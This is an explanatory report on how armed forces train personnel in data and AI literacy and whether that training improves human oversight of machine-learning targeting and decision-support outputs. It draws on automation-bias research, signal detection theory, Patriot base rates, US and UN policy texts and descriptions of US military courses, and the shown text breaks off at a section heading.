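# Military training in data literacy and human oversight of algorithm-driven decisions

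## What data literacy means in an armed force, and why oversight is said to depend on it

Data literacy is the ability to read, question, work with and argue from data, including judging where data came from and what they cannot show. Armed forces need it for routine tasks such as tracking spare parts and sickness returns. They need it more now that commanders and operators receive the outputs of machine-learning systems, which are programs that derive their rules from examples rather than from a programmer. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists current military uses of such systems, including identifying friendly and enemy forces, routing units, allocating supplies and setting priorities for medical care. Armed forces rely on human judgement to catch these systems' mistakes. Training is supposed to make that judgement good enough, but it might instead make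 people readier to accept whatever the system produces. An observer would find it hard to tell which had happened, because in both cases the trained person usually agrees with the system.

### A mark on a screen

In an ordinary case, an intelligence analyst reviews drone images. The software has drawn a box round an object beside a treeline and labelled it "hostile vehicle, 0.87". The analyst must either reject the label or pass it on to people who may decide to strike the object.

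The box comes from a model, a mathematical function that takes in the pixels of an image and returns numbers. The model has a very large number of adjustable values. Engineers run it on many images that people have already labelled with the right answers (the training data), and adjust the values a little at a time so that the output moves closer to those answers. Nobody writes a description of a hostile vehicle for the model, so it uses whatever patterns separate the labelled examples, and these can be the wrong ones. If most of the hostile vehicles in the training images stood on sand, sand may raise the score.

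The 0.87 is a score, usually between 0 and 1, that the model gives to a category. It can safely be read as an 87% chance that the object is a hostile vehicle only if somebody has checked, for instance by collecting a thousand objects that scored about 0.87 and finding that roughly 870 of them were hostile vehicles. Even then, the check holds only for the conditions in which the testers made it. If they tested the model over desert in summer, an object that scores 0.87 over snow may be much less than 87% likely to be a hostile vehicle.

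The software draws a box only around objects whose score passes a threshold that a person chose. If the threshold is 0.80, an object that scores 0.79 gets no box and looks the same on the screen as one that scores near zero. If the threshold is lowered to 0.60, the system will find more of the military vehicles but will also put boxes around more tractors. Whoever sets the threshold is deciding whether it is worse to miss a vehicle or to flag a tractor, and the analyst has to work with that decision even if no one has explained it.

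To question the mark, as opposed to refusing it on instinct, the analyst would have to know a good deal:

- Which terrain, seasons, sensors and camera angles the training images covered, and whether today's image resembles them.
- Who attached the labels, and what they meant by "hostile". An image can show the shape of a truck. It cannot normally show whose truck it is.
- Whether anyone has compared the scores with what the objects turned out to be, and where and when they did so.
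- Where the threshold lies, and which error the person who set it wanted to avoid.
- What the model's second choice was. A strong runner-up of "civilian lorry" should worry the analyst more than "hostile vehicle, other type".
- How old the image is, and what the trees or the edge of the frame may hide.
- Whether the enemy knows about the system and uses decoys or camouflage against it.
- Whether a second report of the same vehicle is independent, or rests on the same image.
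- How common hostile vehicles are among everything the system examines (the base rate), because a good model that searches for a rare thing can still produce mostly false marks.

A data-literate person would ask several of these questions about any table of figures: where the data came from, how old they are, and what is missing. Others require AI literacy, which means knowing what machine-learning systems can and cannot do, how they fail, and how to use and check their outputs. The analyst needs both kinds of literacy, but few of the answers appear on the screen. The developers and testers have most of them, so literacy may help the analyst ask the questions but not answer them.

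### Relying too much and relying too little

Software of this kind is a decision-support system, which offers a classification, ranking or recommendation that a person may accept or reject. Human oversight means that a person has a real opportunity and ability to check, question and stop a machine-supported decision. Training can supply the ability but not the opportunity. An analyst who knows everything on the list above is not exercising oversight in this sense if they have only fifteen seconds for each mark and no access to the original image.

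Automation bias is relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to two kinds of error. An analyst makes a commission error by following wrong advice from the machine, such as by passing on a box drawn around a farm truck. An analyst makes an omission error by failing to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, a real missile launcher scores 0.62, which is too low for a box to appear, and the analyst never looks at that corner of the image. If a system is right 95 times in 100 and the analyst has no better information, accepting its marks is sensible, and the five wrong ones are not in themselves evidence of bias.

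Lyell and Coiera, whom Kahn and colleagues cite, reported in 2016 that people in studies made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Analysts may therefore check least carefully when using the systems that armed forces would most like to buy.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite failure, is rejecting machine advice that is good enough to follow. An analyst who once passed along a mark that turned out to be a tractor, and suffered for it, may reject the next ten marks even though nine of them are right. Calibrated trust matches the system's reliability in the conditions at hand. With it, the same analyst would accept a mark fairly readily in open desert at noon, where the system was tested, and look much harder at one under snow-covered trees.

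According to Kahn and colleagues, a person who over-relies on a machine cannot also be averse to it, but a person who does not over-rely is not necessarily averse, so automation bias and aversion are not two ends of one scale. This matters when judging a course, because a lesson full of embarrassing machine errors could lead analysts to reject twice as many marks, which would reduce commission errors without making the analysts better at telling a launcher from a lorry. Signal detection theory offers a way to measure that ability, called discernment, separately from a general readiness to accept advice.

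Officials focus mostly on automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much. Kahn and colleagues give two reasons: current AI errors tend to be plausible but false outputs, which are easy to accept, and people generally blame a harmful action more than an equally harmful failure to act. They think algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust a system too little, can do as much damage in practice.

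### Training as a condition of oversight

The argument is that oversight depends on training because a human check protects against machine error only if the person checking can recognise an error. That requires knowing where the system works and where it fails, which training can teach. The weak point is the assumption that someone who knows a system fails in snow will notice, on a busy shift, that a particular mark is one of those failures. The main official texts turn this assumption about human behaviour into a requirement, though evidence could show it to be false.

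The plainest version of the argument that oversight depends on data literacy is in the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a statement of principles developed by the United States and unveiled at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. Under Provision G, states should ensure that everyone who uses military AI or approves its use is "trained so they sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems". This understanding is meant to help them make judgements that fit the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The provision does not mention algorithm aversion, and a course that taught officers to distrust everything would arguably satisfy the second purpose.

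The declaration is not legally binding. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), 32 states had endorsed it by 1 November 2023. Kahn and colleagues (May 2026) report nearly 60 endorsements as of October 2024. Endorsing states agree to release "appropriate information" on how they carry out the measures, which is the closest the text comes to a check on compliance.

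Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is internal policy binding on the American services. Its main requirement is that weapons with autonomous functions allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that its glossary does not define. Partly to that end, the military departments must certify that operators have been trained in a system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures. They must also establish and periodically review training so that operators and commanders understand how the system's autonomy works and what its limits are under realistic conditions, including adversary interference. Before certain autonomous weapons enter service, three senior officials must verify that the system, its interface, the doctrine and the training have been shown to allow people to exercise that judgement.

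The directive's standard for equipment also depends on training, because it requires the interface to be readily understandable "to trained operators". A screen that confuses a newcomer could therefore pass if training makes up for it. The term "automation bias" does not appear in the directive's policy, responsibilities or glossary.

It is doubtful that any of this applies to the analyst with the 0.87. The directive covers only weapon systems. If the marking software is part of a weapon and an operator still selects each target, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous, so the training duties apply but the senior review before fielding does not. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive that review even for fully autonomous weapons. If the software is separate from any weapon and only passes marks to people, the directive does not cover it. *Defining Autonomy*,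 from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which fuses sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. The Political Declaration is broader. According to an official American account published by Joint Base San Antonio, a military base in Texas, "military AI capabilities" include decision-support systems, even those for payroll and recruiting. The Declaration therefore plainly covers the analyst, but nobody can enforce it.

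The directive was last updated in January 2023, according to a March 2026 briefing by the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the secretary of defence to issue a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year, as CSIS reports. It is unclear whether the department has met that deadline, and the provisions described above are from the 2023 version. In a letter a week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Faster fielding would also matter for training, because instructors can teach a system's limits only after testers have found them.

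The equivalent United Nations text is still a draft. A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In a United Nations transcript, the group's chair describes three years of work on a "rolling text", a draft set of elements for a possible instrument. Under the version of 18 December 2025, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), states would ensure that the capabilities, limitations and likely effects of these weapons are understood, through testing with realistic simulations and "appropriate guidance, training and instructions" for operators and those in the responsible chain of command. Under the May 2025 wording, which Kahn and colleagues quote, states were to take measures to detect, correct or mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". That wording is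 broader than the declaration's provision, in which training is the remedy, because it does not specify the measures, which could include a redesigned screen or a second reviewer as well as a course.

None of this was binding at the end of 2026. When the group produced its final report, Turkey stated its understanding that the references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law, according to another United Nations transcript. In November the convention's review conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate binding rules, which 163 states had called for in a General Assembly committee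 a month earlier.

### How much, in what, and tested how

The declaration sets its training requirement with the word "sufficiently", the directive with "adequate" and "appropriate", and the UN draft with "appropriate". Neither the declaration nor the directive specifies how many hours training should last, how often it should be refreshed, or what happens when an update changes the model after the course. Omitting these details is defensible, because a missile-defence crew and a supply clerk need different amounts of instruction and a figure fixed in 2023 would have become outdated. But the wording is also vague enough that almost any programme complies.

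The content of the training is just as loosely defined. "Capabilities and limitations" could mean a lecture on machine learning in general or the record of one system's errors by terrain and season. The analyst with the marked vehicle needs the error record. The declaration calls for data sources that "relevant defense personnel" can audit, but it does not specify that these personnel include the people at the screen. The directive comes closer to what the analyst needs because it ties training to the particular system and to realistic conditions.

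In the United States, the office that helps manage education on the Pentagon's responsible-AI guidelines had authority for ten posts but had filled only three by February, congressional auditors reported in October 2026, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The auditors also surveyed ten officials, each working on a different military AI project, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. Without monitoring, instructors cannot know whether a score of 0.87 is still as reliable as it was in testing.

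How to test whether the training worked gets the least attention. An armed force could check whether people attended, whether they can recite a system's limits, or whether they accept its correct outputs and reject its wrong ones. Only the last check bears directly on oversight. It requires a set of cases with known answers, including some that the machine gets wrong, and a comparison with people who have not taken the course. The demonstration that the directive requires before fielding could take this form, but does not have to. The directive also sets no pass mark for the operators whom the services must certify, so a service could certify them on attendance alone.

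## How knowledge of data could improve a decision, and how it could fail to

A course improves oversight only if what people learn makes them respond better to a particular mark or alarm. Base rates are a good place to start, because the arithmetic is easy and a crew could know the figures before its shift.

### An alarm that is usually wrong

Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computers classify what its radar detects and can fire interceptor missiles automatically. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Department of Defense, studied how Patriot performed in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Over 30 days, Patriot units engaged 9 ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

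The board's public summary gives no error rates for the classification software. If the software were very good, catching 99% of missiles and wrongly flagging 0.1% of aircraft, it would raise an alarm for about 9 missiles (0.99 × 9 = 8.9) and 41 aircraft (0.001 × 41,000). About 18% of the roughly 50 alarms would be right.

People find this surprising because two different percentages sound alike. In the example, 99% of missiles set off an alarm, but only 18% of alarms come from missiles. An operator who knows only the 99% will believe almost every alarm.

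Operators would be right to trust the same classifier's alarms in a war with as many missiles as aircraft. If 1,000 of each crossed the sky, it would give 990 true alarms and 1 false one. According to the board, Patriot ran largely automatically and its operators had learned to trust the software, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. That training did not suit a sky full of friendly aircraft, and Patriot units shot down two of them.

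Even the estimate of 41 false alarms may be too low, because an aircraft can pass several batteries on one sortie. The board put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft "in the millions", given 60 Patriot fire units. At the same 0.1% error rate, a million observations would produce 1,000 false alarms. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) gives a similar example from factory inspection. If a model is right about 95% of single images, but each item needs 30 images and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error per item is 78.5%. A data-literate officer given an accuracy figure would therefore ask what the testers counted.

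A crew may still be right to act on an alarm that is correct only 18% of the time. Ignoring all 50 alarms would spare every friendly aircraft but let every missile through. If firing and holding fire are the only choices, firing makes sense when failing to stop a real missile would be more than about 4.6 times as bad as shooting at a friendly aircraft (82 divided by 18). *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives the general rule that the best threshold for acting depends on how common targets are, how well the sensor separates them from everything else, and how good or bad each outcome would be.

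A crew can use the base rate to decide how readily to accept alarms in general, but not to identify which 9 of the 50 alarms are missiles.

### Why the score does not settle it

A score describes a single object, but it may not fill this gap because, like the analyst's 0.87, it need not be a probability. The last step of a typical classifier only converts its raw numbers into positive values that add up to one across the categories. Training also tends to make the scores too high, because a large model can keep raising them after it labels nearly all the training images correctly.

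Even a score that testers have checked is accurate as a probability only for a mix of cases similar to the one they used. Suppose they used equal numbers of missiles and aircraft, and found that 99% of the objects scoring 0.99 were missiles. A score of 0.99 is then 99 times as common among missiles as among aircraft. In Iraq there were about 4,600 sorties for each missile, so the odds would still be about 46 to 1 against an object with that score being a missile. The same score from the same model would then correspond to a probability of about 2%.

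Accuracy falls when conditions differ from those in the training data. Stadelmann and colleagues compare training to fitting a curve through a scatter of points. The curve stays near the truth where the points lie close together, but it can go almost anywhere where there are few points or none. The model still produces an answer in those gaps, often with a high score. Such gaps are likely in war. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher on military technology, who argues that battlefield data will always vary more than the limited sample used to build and verify a system.

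In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* reports that engineers trained the program to find a single missile seen at an oblique angle, then asked it to find several missiles seen from almost directly above. Its apparent success rate was 90% and its real one about 25%, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. These figures come from Simpson's remarks rather than a published evaluation, and because the angle and the number of missiles both changed, they don't show which change caused the poor performance. An operator with some AI literacy could have predicted that accuracy would drop, but without test results from the new angle, they probably could not have predicted 25% rather than, say, 70%.

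Data literacy helps more when the operator also knows something that is not in the model. In a hypothetical case from Stadelmann and colleagues, a system ranks a site as a high-priority target because the site resembles hostile ones in earlier conflicts. But the activity there now comes from civilian supply traffic, which began after developers had collected the training data. An operator who knows the area and understands that the model matches old patterns would have a reason to look again.

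### Two courses with the same result

A service can use signal detection theory to assess whether data literacy training improved its members' decisions. Researchers first used the theory to describe how well people pick out a real signal from noise. It offers a better measure than the share of correct decisions before and after the course, which can mislead. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied it to human oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treating wrong outputs as the signal a person has to detect.

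The theory assumes that a person judges how believable each piece of advice seems and accepts any that passes some cut-off. Right advice tends to seem more believable than wrong advice, but not always. Training could widen the difference in how believable right and wrong advice seem, which would improve the person's discernment, or it could move the cut-off, which would only make the person more or less ready to accept advice.

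Discernment is measured by d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, counted in standard deviations. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A person who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero, however much or little they accept. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use this formula alongside a second one for the cut-off:

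c = −½ [z(share of right advice accepted) + z(share of wrong advice accepted)]

A negative c means the person leans towards accepting advice, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting it. Both formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, which may not be true for real operators.

A hypothetical system gives right advice in 80 of 100 cases. The task has two possible answers, so rejecting wrong advice gives the correct answer. Untrained staff accept 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice. Some of them take Course A and others take Course B.

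| Group | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c | Correct decisions when 80 of 100 pieces of advice are right | Correct decisions when 50 of 100 are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| After Course A | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 | 80 | 65 |
| After Course B | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 80 | 80 |

The untrained staff accept 56 of the 80 right pieces of advice and reject 14 of the 20 wrong ones, for a total of 70 correct decisions. After Course A they accept 72 of the right pieces and reject 8 of the wrong ones, and after Course B the figures are 64 and 16. Both courses raise the total to 80, so a commander who saw only the totals would rate them equally.

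But Course A has not made its graduates better at telling good advice from bad. Their d′ is very slightly below the untrained figure. They accept more advice, which raises their score because most of it is right. A person who approved everything without looking at it would also score 80. The graduates also make 12 commission errors, against 6 before the course and 4 after Course B. If each of those errors is a strike on a farm truck, Course A has doubled the number of such strikes while improving the headline result.

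The difference appears in the totals when the system gets worse. If its advice becomes right only half the time, perhaps because the fighting has moved from desert to snow, Course A's graduates fall to 65, below the untrained staff, while Course B's stay at 80. This assumes that people keep accepting the same shares of right and wrong advice. A gain in accuracy alone cannot show that training improved oversight, so a test has to measure separately how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

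Being more willing to accept advice can also improve decisions. On the same assumptions, if the advice were right 95% of the time, Course A's graduates would make 87.5 correct decisions in 100 and Course B's would still make 80. Berger and colleagues find the same pattern in their model, where accepting more advice helps when the machine is more accurate than the person and can hurt when the person is more accurate. One of the ten datasets they analysed asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The people were right 51% of the time on their own, and the machine 87%. A course that only persuaded them to accept more advice would have helped.

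Across all ten datasets, which cover tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and recognising doctored videos, people tended to reject advice. When their own judgement differed from the machine's, they took its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. Those rates give a d′ of only about 0.4. This test is harder than the one in the table because it leaves out the easy cases where person and machine agree from the start. None of the datasets is military, but the results suggest that officials who worry only about automation bias could be preparing for the less common error, at least in tasks like these.

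Experiments also confirm that measuring accuracy can miss a change in how much evidence people require before making a judgement. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some received tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say the theme was there. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but the recommendations reduced the evidence they required just as much.

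Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias", which may be too strong. Their participants began with a marked tendency to say that no theme was present, and the recommendations reduced that tendency without reversing it. The cut-off also applies to participants' judgements about the puzzle, not about the advice. Still, an evaluation that reported only accuracy would not have shown the change.

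A civilian course has had the reverse problem. Over a million people have played Bad News, an online game that teaches players to recognise misinformation by having them spread it themselves. Early researchers found that players rated false headlines as less reliable afterwards, and took this as a sign of success. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) reports that when researchers reanalysed the data to separate better recognition of false headlines from general suspicion, they mostly found that players had become more suspicious of all headlines, including true ones.

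One large Indian study was an exception, finding a clear improvement in telling true headlines from false. But all participants saw one set of headlines before the game and a different set after it, so the second set may just have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and varied which set came first. Both the improvement and the rise in suspicion disappeared. A few other recent experiments do report small gains in discernment.

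The choice of test items can also make training appear to help when it doesn't. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* points out that if the false items in a test look true at first and the true items look doubtful, a general change in suspicion can be mistaken for learning. A military course would have the same problem if its final exercise consisted mostly of machine errors, because a class that had learned only to reject everything would do very well.

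### What literacy cannot supply

Course B is still only an assumption. Its graduates could reject 80% of wrong advice while accepting 80% of right advice only if they could perceive some difference between the two. Stadelmann and colleagues want everyone involved with such systems to understand the basics of machine learning, but they accept that this is not enough. They expect oversight to help most when operators can evaluate an output independently, have time to verify it, and work with an interface that supports checking. They also warn that training may make people overconfident.

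#### Nothing to check against

Two marks on the analyst's screen may have the same score, terrain and kind of blurred shape, even though one is a launcher and the other is a lorry. If the analyst has no other information, no amount of education will let them accept one and reject the other except by luck. Over many such pairs, they will accept right and wrong marks equally often, so their d′ will be zero.

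In the Patriot example, checking alarms against an independent sensor could make them much more reliable. Suppose a second sensor, whose errors are independent of the first's, confirms 95% of real missiles and mistakenly confirms 5% of aircraft. If the crew checks all 50 alarms against it, about 8.5 of the 9 true alarms and 2 of the 41 false ones will be confirmed, so about 80% of the confirmed alarms will be right. But if the second source is another display of the same radar track, it will confirm all 50 alarms, and only 18% will be right. The crew can ask which kind of source they have, but asking will not give them an independent sensor.

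The machine's own output can carry the missing information. If wrong marks usually score 0.81 and right ones 0.97, an analyst who knows this can partly tell them apart from the screen alone. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that a less accurate AI can lead to better human decisions than a more accurate one if its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Data literacy can improve decisions in this way, but only if engineers have built a system with informative scores. It also fails in cases like the Air Force test, where apparent success stayed high while accuracy collapsed.

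A person's own knowledge of the situation is another source of independent information. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force official argues that people can second-guess AI in narrow uses because they still have a good intuition of what the result should look like. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives an example in which some AI-generated strike plans paired a target with an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. Someone who knows the weather and the weapon can catch that mistake with very little machine-learning theory, so for errors of this kind, a meteorology lesson might improve oversight more than a lesson on neural networks.

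Organisations can protect this independent judgement by asking for it before anyone sees the AI's answer. Berger and colleagues tested such a procedure on their ten datasets. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer. This beat giving people AI advice by about 4.5 percentage points on average, with no extra training. The procedure needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

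The procedure did better overall because it confirmed the AI more often when the AI was right, but when the AI was wrong, it did about 12 points worse than people who received advice directly. The second person rejected only 47% of the AI's wrong answers, because the cases that mislead machines often mislead people too. This can happen even when the two work separately, especially if both are looking at the same photograph. An armed force that mainly wants people to catch machine errors might reasonably turn this procedure down despite its better average.

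#### Too little time

Independent information does not help someone who cannot consult it before deciding. In an American experiment called DASH-2, AI tools took about eight seconds to produce ten plans for striking a set of targets, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Not all of the AI plans would have worked, according to ThreatBeat's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, a summary of reporting by Breaking Defense (2025). If one reviewer needed two minutes to check each plan properly, checking all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write their three.

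Reviewers may not need to check every plan. Stadelmann and colleagues recommend that people concentrate on anomalies, cases near the limits of what the system can handle, and irreversible decisions. Data literacy should help reviewers choose which plans to check, since it involves knowing where errors are likely. But they then accept the remaining plans based on the system's general record. In the table's terms, they may have Course B's discernment only for the few plans they examine.

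#### Answers that do not exist yet

When a system marks a launcher beside trees in an image, a closer look could show whether the launcher is there. Other systems predict events, such as that a convoy will be ambushed on a certain road or that a certain man will take part in an attack. No sensor can confirm these predictions when an officer has to decide whether to act on them, but the officer can ask whether the data are sound and whether similar predictions have come true.

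In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues used, members of the public predicted whether convicted offenders would be arrested again within three years, with help from a model that was right 67% of the time. The researchers could score the answers only because they used old cases whose outcomes they already knew.

Armed forces can test forecasts on old cases too, but they must then rely on the next conflict resembling the last one. Results from current operations are even harder to use, because acting on a forecast can prevent anyone from learning whether it was right. If the commander sends the convoy by another road and no ambush takes place, the forecast may have been wrong, or the enemy may have been waiting on the original road. If soldiers detain the man, nobody learns what he would have done. Forecasts that commanders ignore do get tested, but these are probably the ones that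 seemed least convincing, so their accuracy is a poor guide to that of the others. Without known outcomes, nobody can calculate d′, and instructors cannot show the class which forecasts were wrong.

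## Course documents: what armed forces teach

Ten American courses have public descriptions dating from 2021 to 2026, and none mentions testing whether students accept correct machine outputs and reject wrong ones. One course, a workshop for staff at Air University, includes an exercise in criticising AI outputs. The descriptions of the others mostly cover how many people attended, what they built and what they thought of the course.

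Many of these descriptions are news stories by military public affairs offices, which want the courses to look good. The rest include an order, a workshop listing and articles by people who work in the field. A news story may leave out a lesson on model failure that is in the syllabus, so a topic's absence from a description is only weak evidence that the course doesn't teach it. The descriptions do suggest what the organisers thought worth advertising.

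### Data literacy before the chatbots

The Department of Defense's 2020 AI Education Strategy emphasised finding and reducing bias in AI, the limits of advanced analytics in operations, and the ethics of human-machine teams, according to *More than Math* (Blue, Smith and McCue, 2021). The strategy also divided the workforce into "archetypes", some for people who buy, manage or adopt AI without building it. So the department recognised that people in non-technical roles need to know how models go wrong.

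Training for these groups came slowly. Three years later, *An AI-Ready Military Workforce* (Cruickshank, 2023) reported that the department's chief digital and AI office was still experimenting with a "Lead AI" course for senior leaders. The office had also described an "Embed AI" role for people who maintain AI systems, but there seemed to be no training for it. It is unclear whether the department still uses the strategy. The Marine Corps order that made an AI course compulsory in May 2026 cited the service's own 2025 implementation plan instead of the strategy.

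Data Literacy 101 began separately, at the US Military Academy at West Point. Colonel Nicholas Clark, who teaches statistics there, created the ten-hour course in 2021 while spending a year with an operational unit. In an Amstat News interview, *Getting to Know Col. Nicholas Clark of West Point* (2024), he says soldiers were collecting badly labelled, inconsistent or unusable data. He also found that units did not know what question they wanted the data to answer, or changed it halfway through the analysis. His course therefore teaches people to frame a question, then to read, work with, analyse and communicate data.

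The course aimed to give data scientists better material and was only partly about oversight. Learning to label a spreadsheet properly does not give a soldier practice in doubting a model. But Clark makes an argument that also applies to oversight. He says most of the data the Army collects is redundant, so people who think they have a lot of information are looking at the same thing repeatedly. An officer who understands this would ask whether two reports of a launcher come from two sensors or from one image.

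The course spread quickly. *513th MI Brigade Uses Innovative Solution to Increase Data Literacy* (Moore, 2023) reports that over 450 people in one Army intelligence brigade had completed a 16-hour version. Students kept asking for examples closer to intelligence work, so the brigade's instructors rewrote the material. *NETCOM helps apply Data Literacy to global mission* (Ringold, 2023) describes a ten-hour version that the Army's network command ran in September 2023, which included how to judge whether data are trustworthy.

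West Point could not keep sending instructors round the country, so it began to train other people to teach the course. *The power of data* (Bartelt, 2024) describes a five-day event in June 2024 where about 140 participants studied the four lessons, how to teach them and how to assess data literacy in their own organisations. That is the latest dated run of Data Literacy 101 under West Point's name. Units may still be teaching the course, since the aim was for them to carry on by themselves, but there is no public count of how many do.

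Data literacy courses have continued in other forms. In September 2025, the Army War College held its fourth Executive Data Literacy Course, a two-day course for 25 senior leaders, according to the American military's media service (DVIDS, 2025). The Army's Signal School planned an 80-hour Data Foundations Course in 2023 for warrant officers and others who work with data. *West Point Center for Data Analysis and Statistics hosts data literacy training* (Dower-Rogers, 2023) lists basic statistical methods and the analysis of complex data sets among the Data Foundations Course's subjects. Its students might well learn the arithmetic of base rates, but the operators who oversee algorithms' output are unlikely to be among them.

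Even in these years, some data courses were largely about software. The U.S. Army's *Data Training Program Equips Military Leaders with Critical Skills for Modern Operations* describes a course at Fort Cavazos in Texas that pairs data literacy with Power BI, Microsoft's program for making charts and dashboards. A seminar for non-commissioned officers offered the "top waves" of Excel and data analytics, according to the U.S. Army's *NCOLCoE Teaches the Data Foundations Seminar*.

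### A programme built around analysts

The Joint Special Operations Command runs some of the most sensitive American military missions, and its Intelligence Brigade has its own data literacy programme. The programme puts more weight on catching model errors than most other courses do, and analysts learn to look for biased algorithms. Blue and colleagues, who refer to it as "our" programme, warn that bias is most persuasive when the output seems to confirm what everyone already believes. For example, an analyst who expects launchers along a treeline is less likely to notice that the model has been marking every long vehicle there as a launcher.

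The main example is face recognition. Developers trained early systems mostly on pictures of light-skinned men, and the systems did much worse on women and people of colour. Even technically skilled users kept relying on the systems until the failures became obvious.

The basic course follows the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining, a civilian method for working through a problem with data. It has six stages. Applied to the vehicle-marking software, they would run roughly as follows:

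1. Decide what the commander needs to know, such as whether launchers have moved into a valley.
2. Examine the available data, including which terrain and seasons the images cover.
3. Prepare the data, for instance by removing duplicate images and correcting labels.
4. Build or choose a model.
5. Evaluate it against cases with known answers.
6. Put it to use and watch how it performs.

The brigade's instructors want analysts to treat the process as a checklist with prompts to stop, think and look for bias. This could help more than general knowledge of machine learning, because a prompt raises the question of bias at the right time. But it can't supply the answer if no one has tested the model in the conditions where it is being used. Analysts can also start ticking off the prompts without thinking, and Blue and colleagues accept that the method "will not catch everything".

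The article also argues that users should understand models because they will not trust or use a model that nobody can explain to them. An explanation may therefore serve to win acceptance as well as to expose faults, and the article gives no results that separate the two. It also does not give the length of the course or any student scores.

The Army's intelligence school took a similar approach in its advanced course for warrant officers, who are technical specialists. Cruickshank reports that students received an overview of machine learning, saw what AI failures look like, and learned where they might encounter AI systems in intelligence work. Instructors then had them pick a problem in their own work that AI could help with and plan a solution.

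### The courses of 2026

In December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff commercial language models on a secure network. Engineers train these models on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, a small piece of text, and the models write by predicting one token after another. They can produce an invented regulation as fluently as a real one, and the user normally sees no confidence score beside it.

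Secretary Pete Hegseth told all staff to start using AI at once. "AI should be in your battle rhythm every single day," he wrote, as quoted by the Air Force's Personnel Center in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. By July 2026, GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users, according to Kelley (2026) in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. The training that followed had to reach many people quickly.

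#### Forty-five minutes for every Marine

The largest compulsory course, which is also the shortest, is a 45-minute online course for U.S. Marines. The Marine Corps' original order, *MANDATORY COMPLETION OF THE BASIC ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE COURSE* (2026), requires every active and reserve Marine to finish it by 31 December 2026. New Marines have 12 months after entry-level training to finish, and nobody has to repeat the course.

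The Marine Corps course covers basic concepts, practical applications and how AI can support decisions, and it emphasises awareness over technical expertise. A spokesman added that it includes "responsible use considerations" and interviews with experts on policy and operations, according to Military Times' *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year's end* (2026). Students practise on GenAI.mil, or on a commercial model if they use their own phones or computers. The service records completion, and the order does not mention a test.

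The order's desired result is for Marines to have "an intrinsic motivation to continue their risk-informed experimentation with AI tools" and so work faster. "Risk-informed" leaves some room for caution, and a Marine who is eager to use a chatbot every day could still check every answer. But more use means more errors to catch. Suppose a unit goes from 100 questions a week to 1,000, and 5% of the answers are wrong. Wrong answers would rise from 5 a week to 50. If training enabled Marines to reject 80% of them, 10 would still get through, twice as many as if the unit had kept to 100 questions and checked nothing.

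Intermediate and advanced courses are due in the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. They may deal with checking in more depth.

#### Deciding what to hand over

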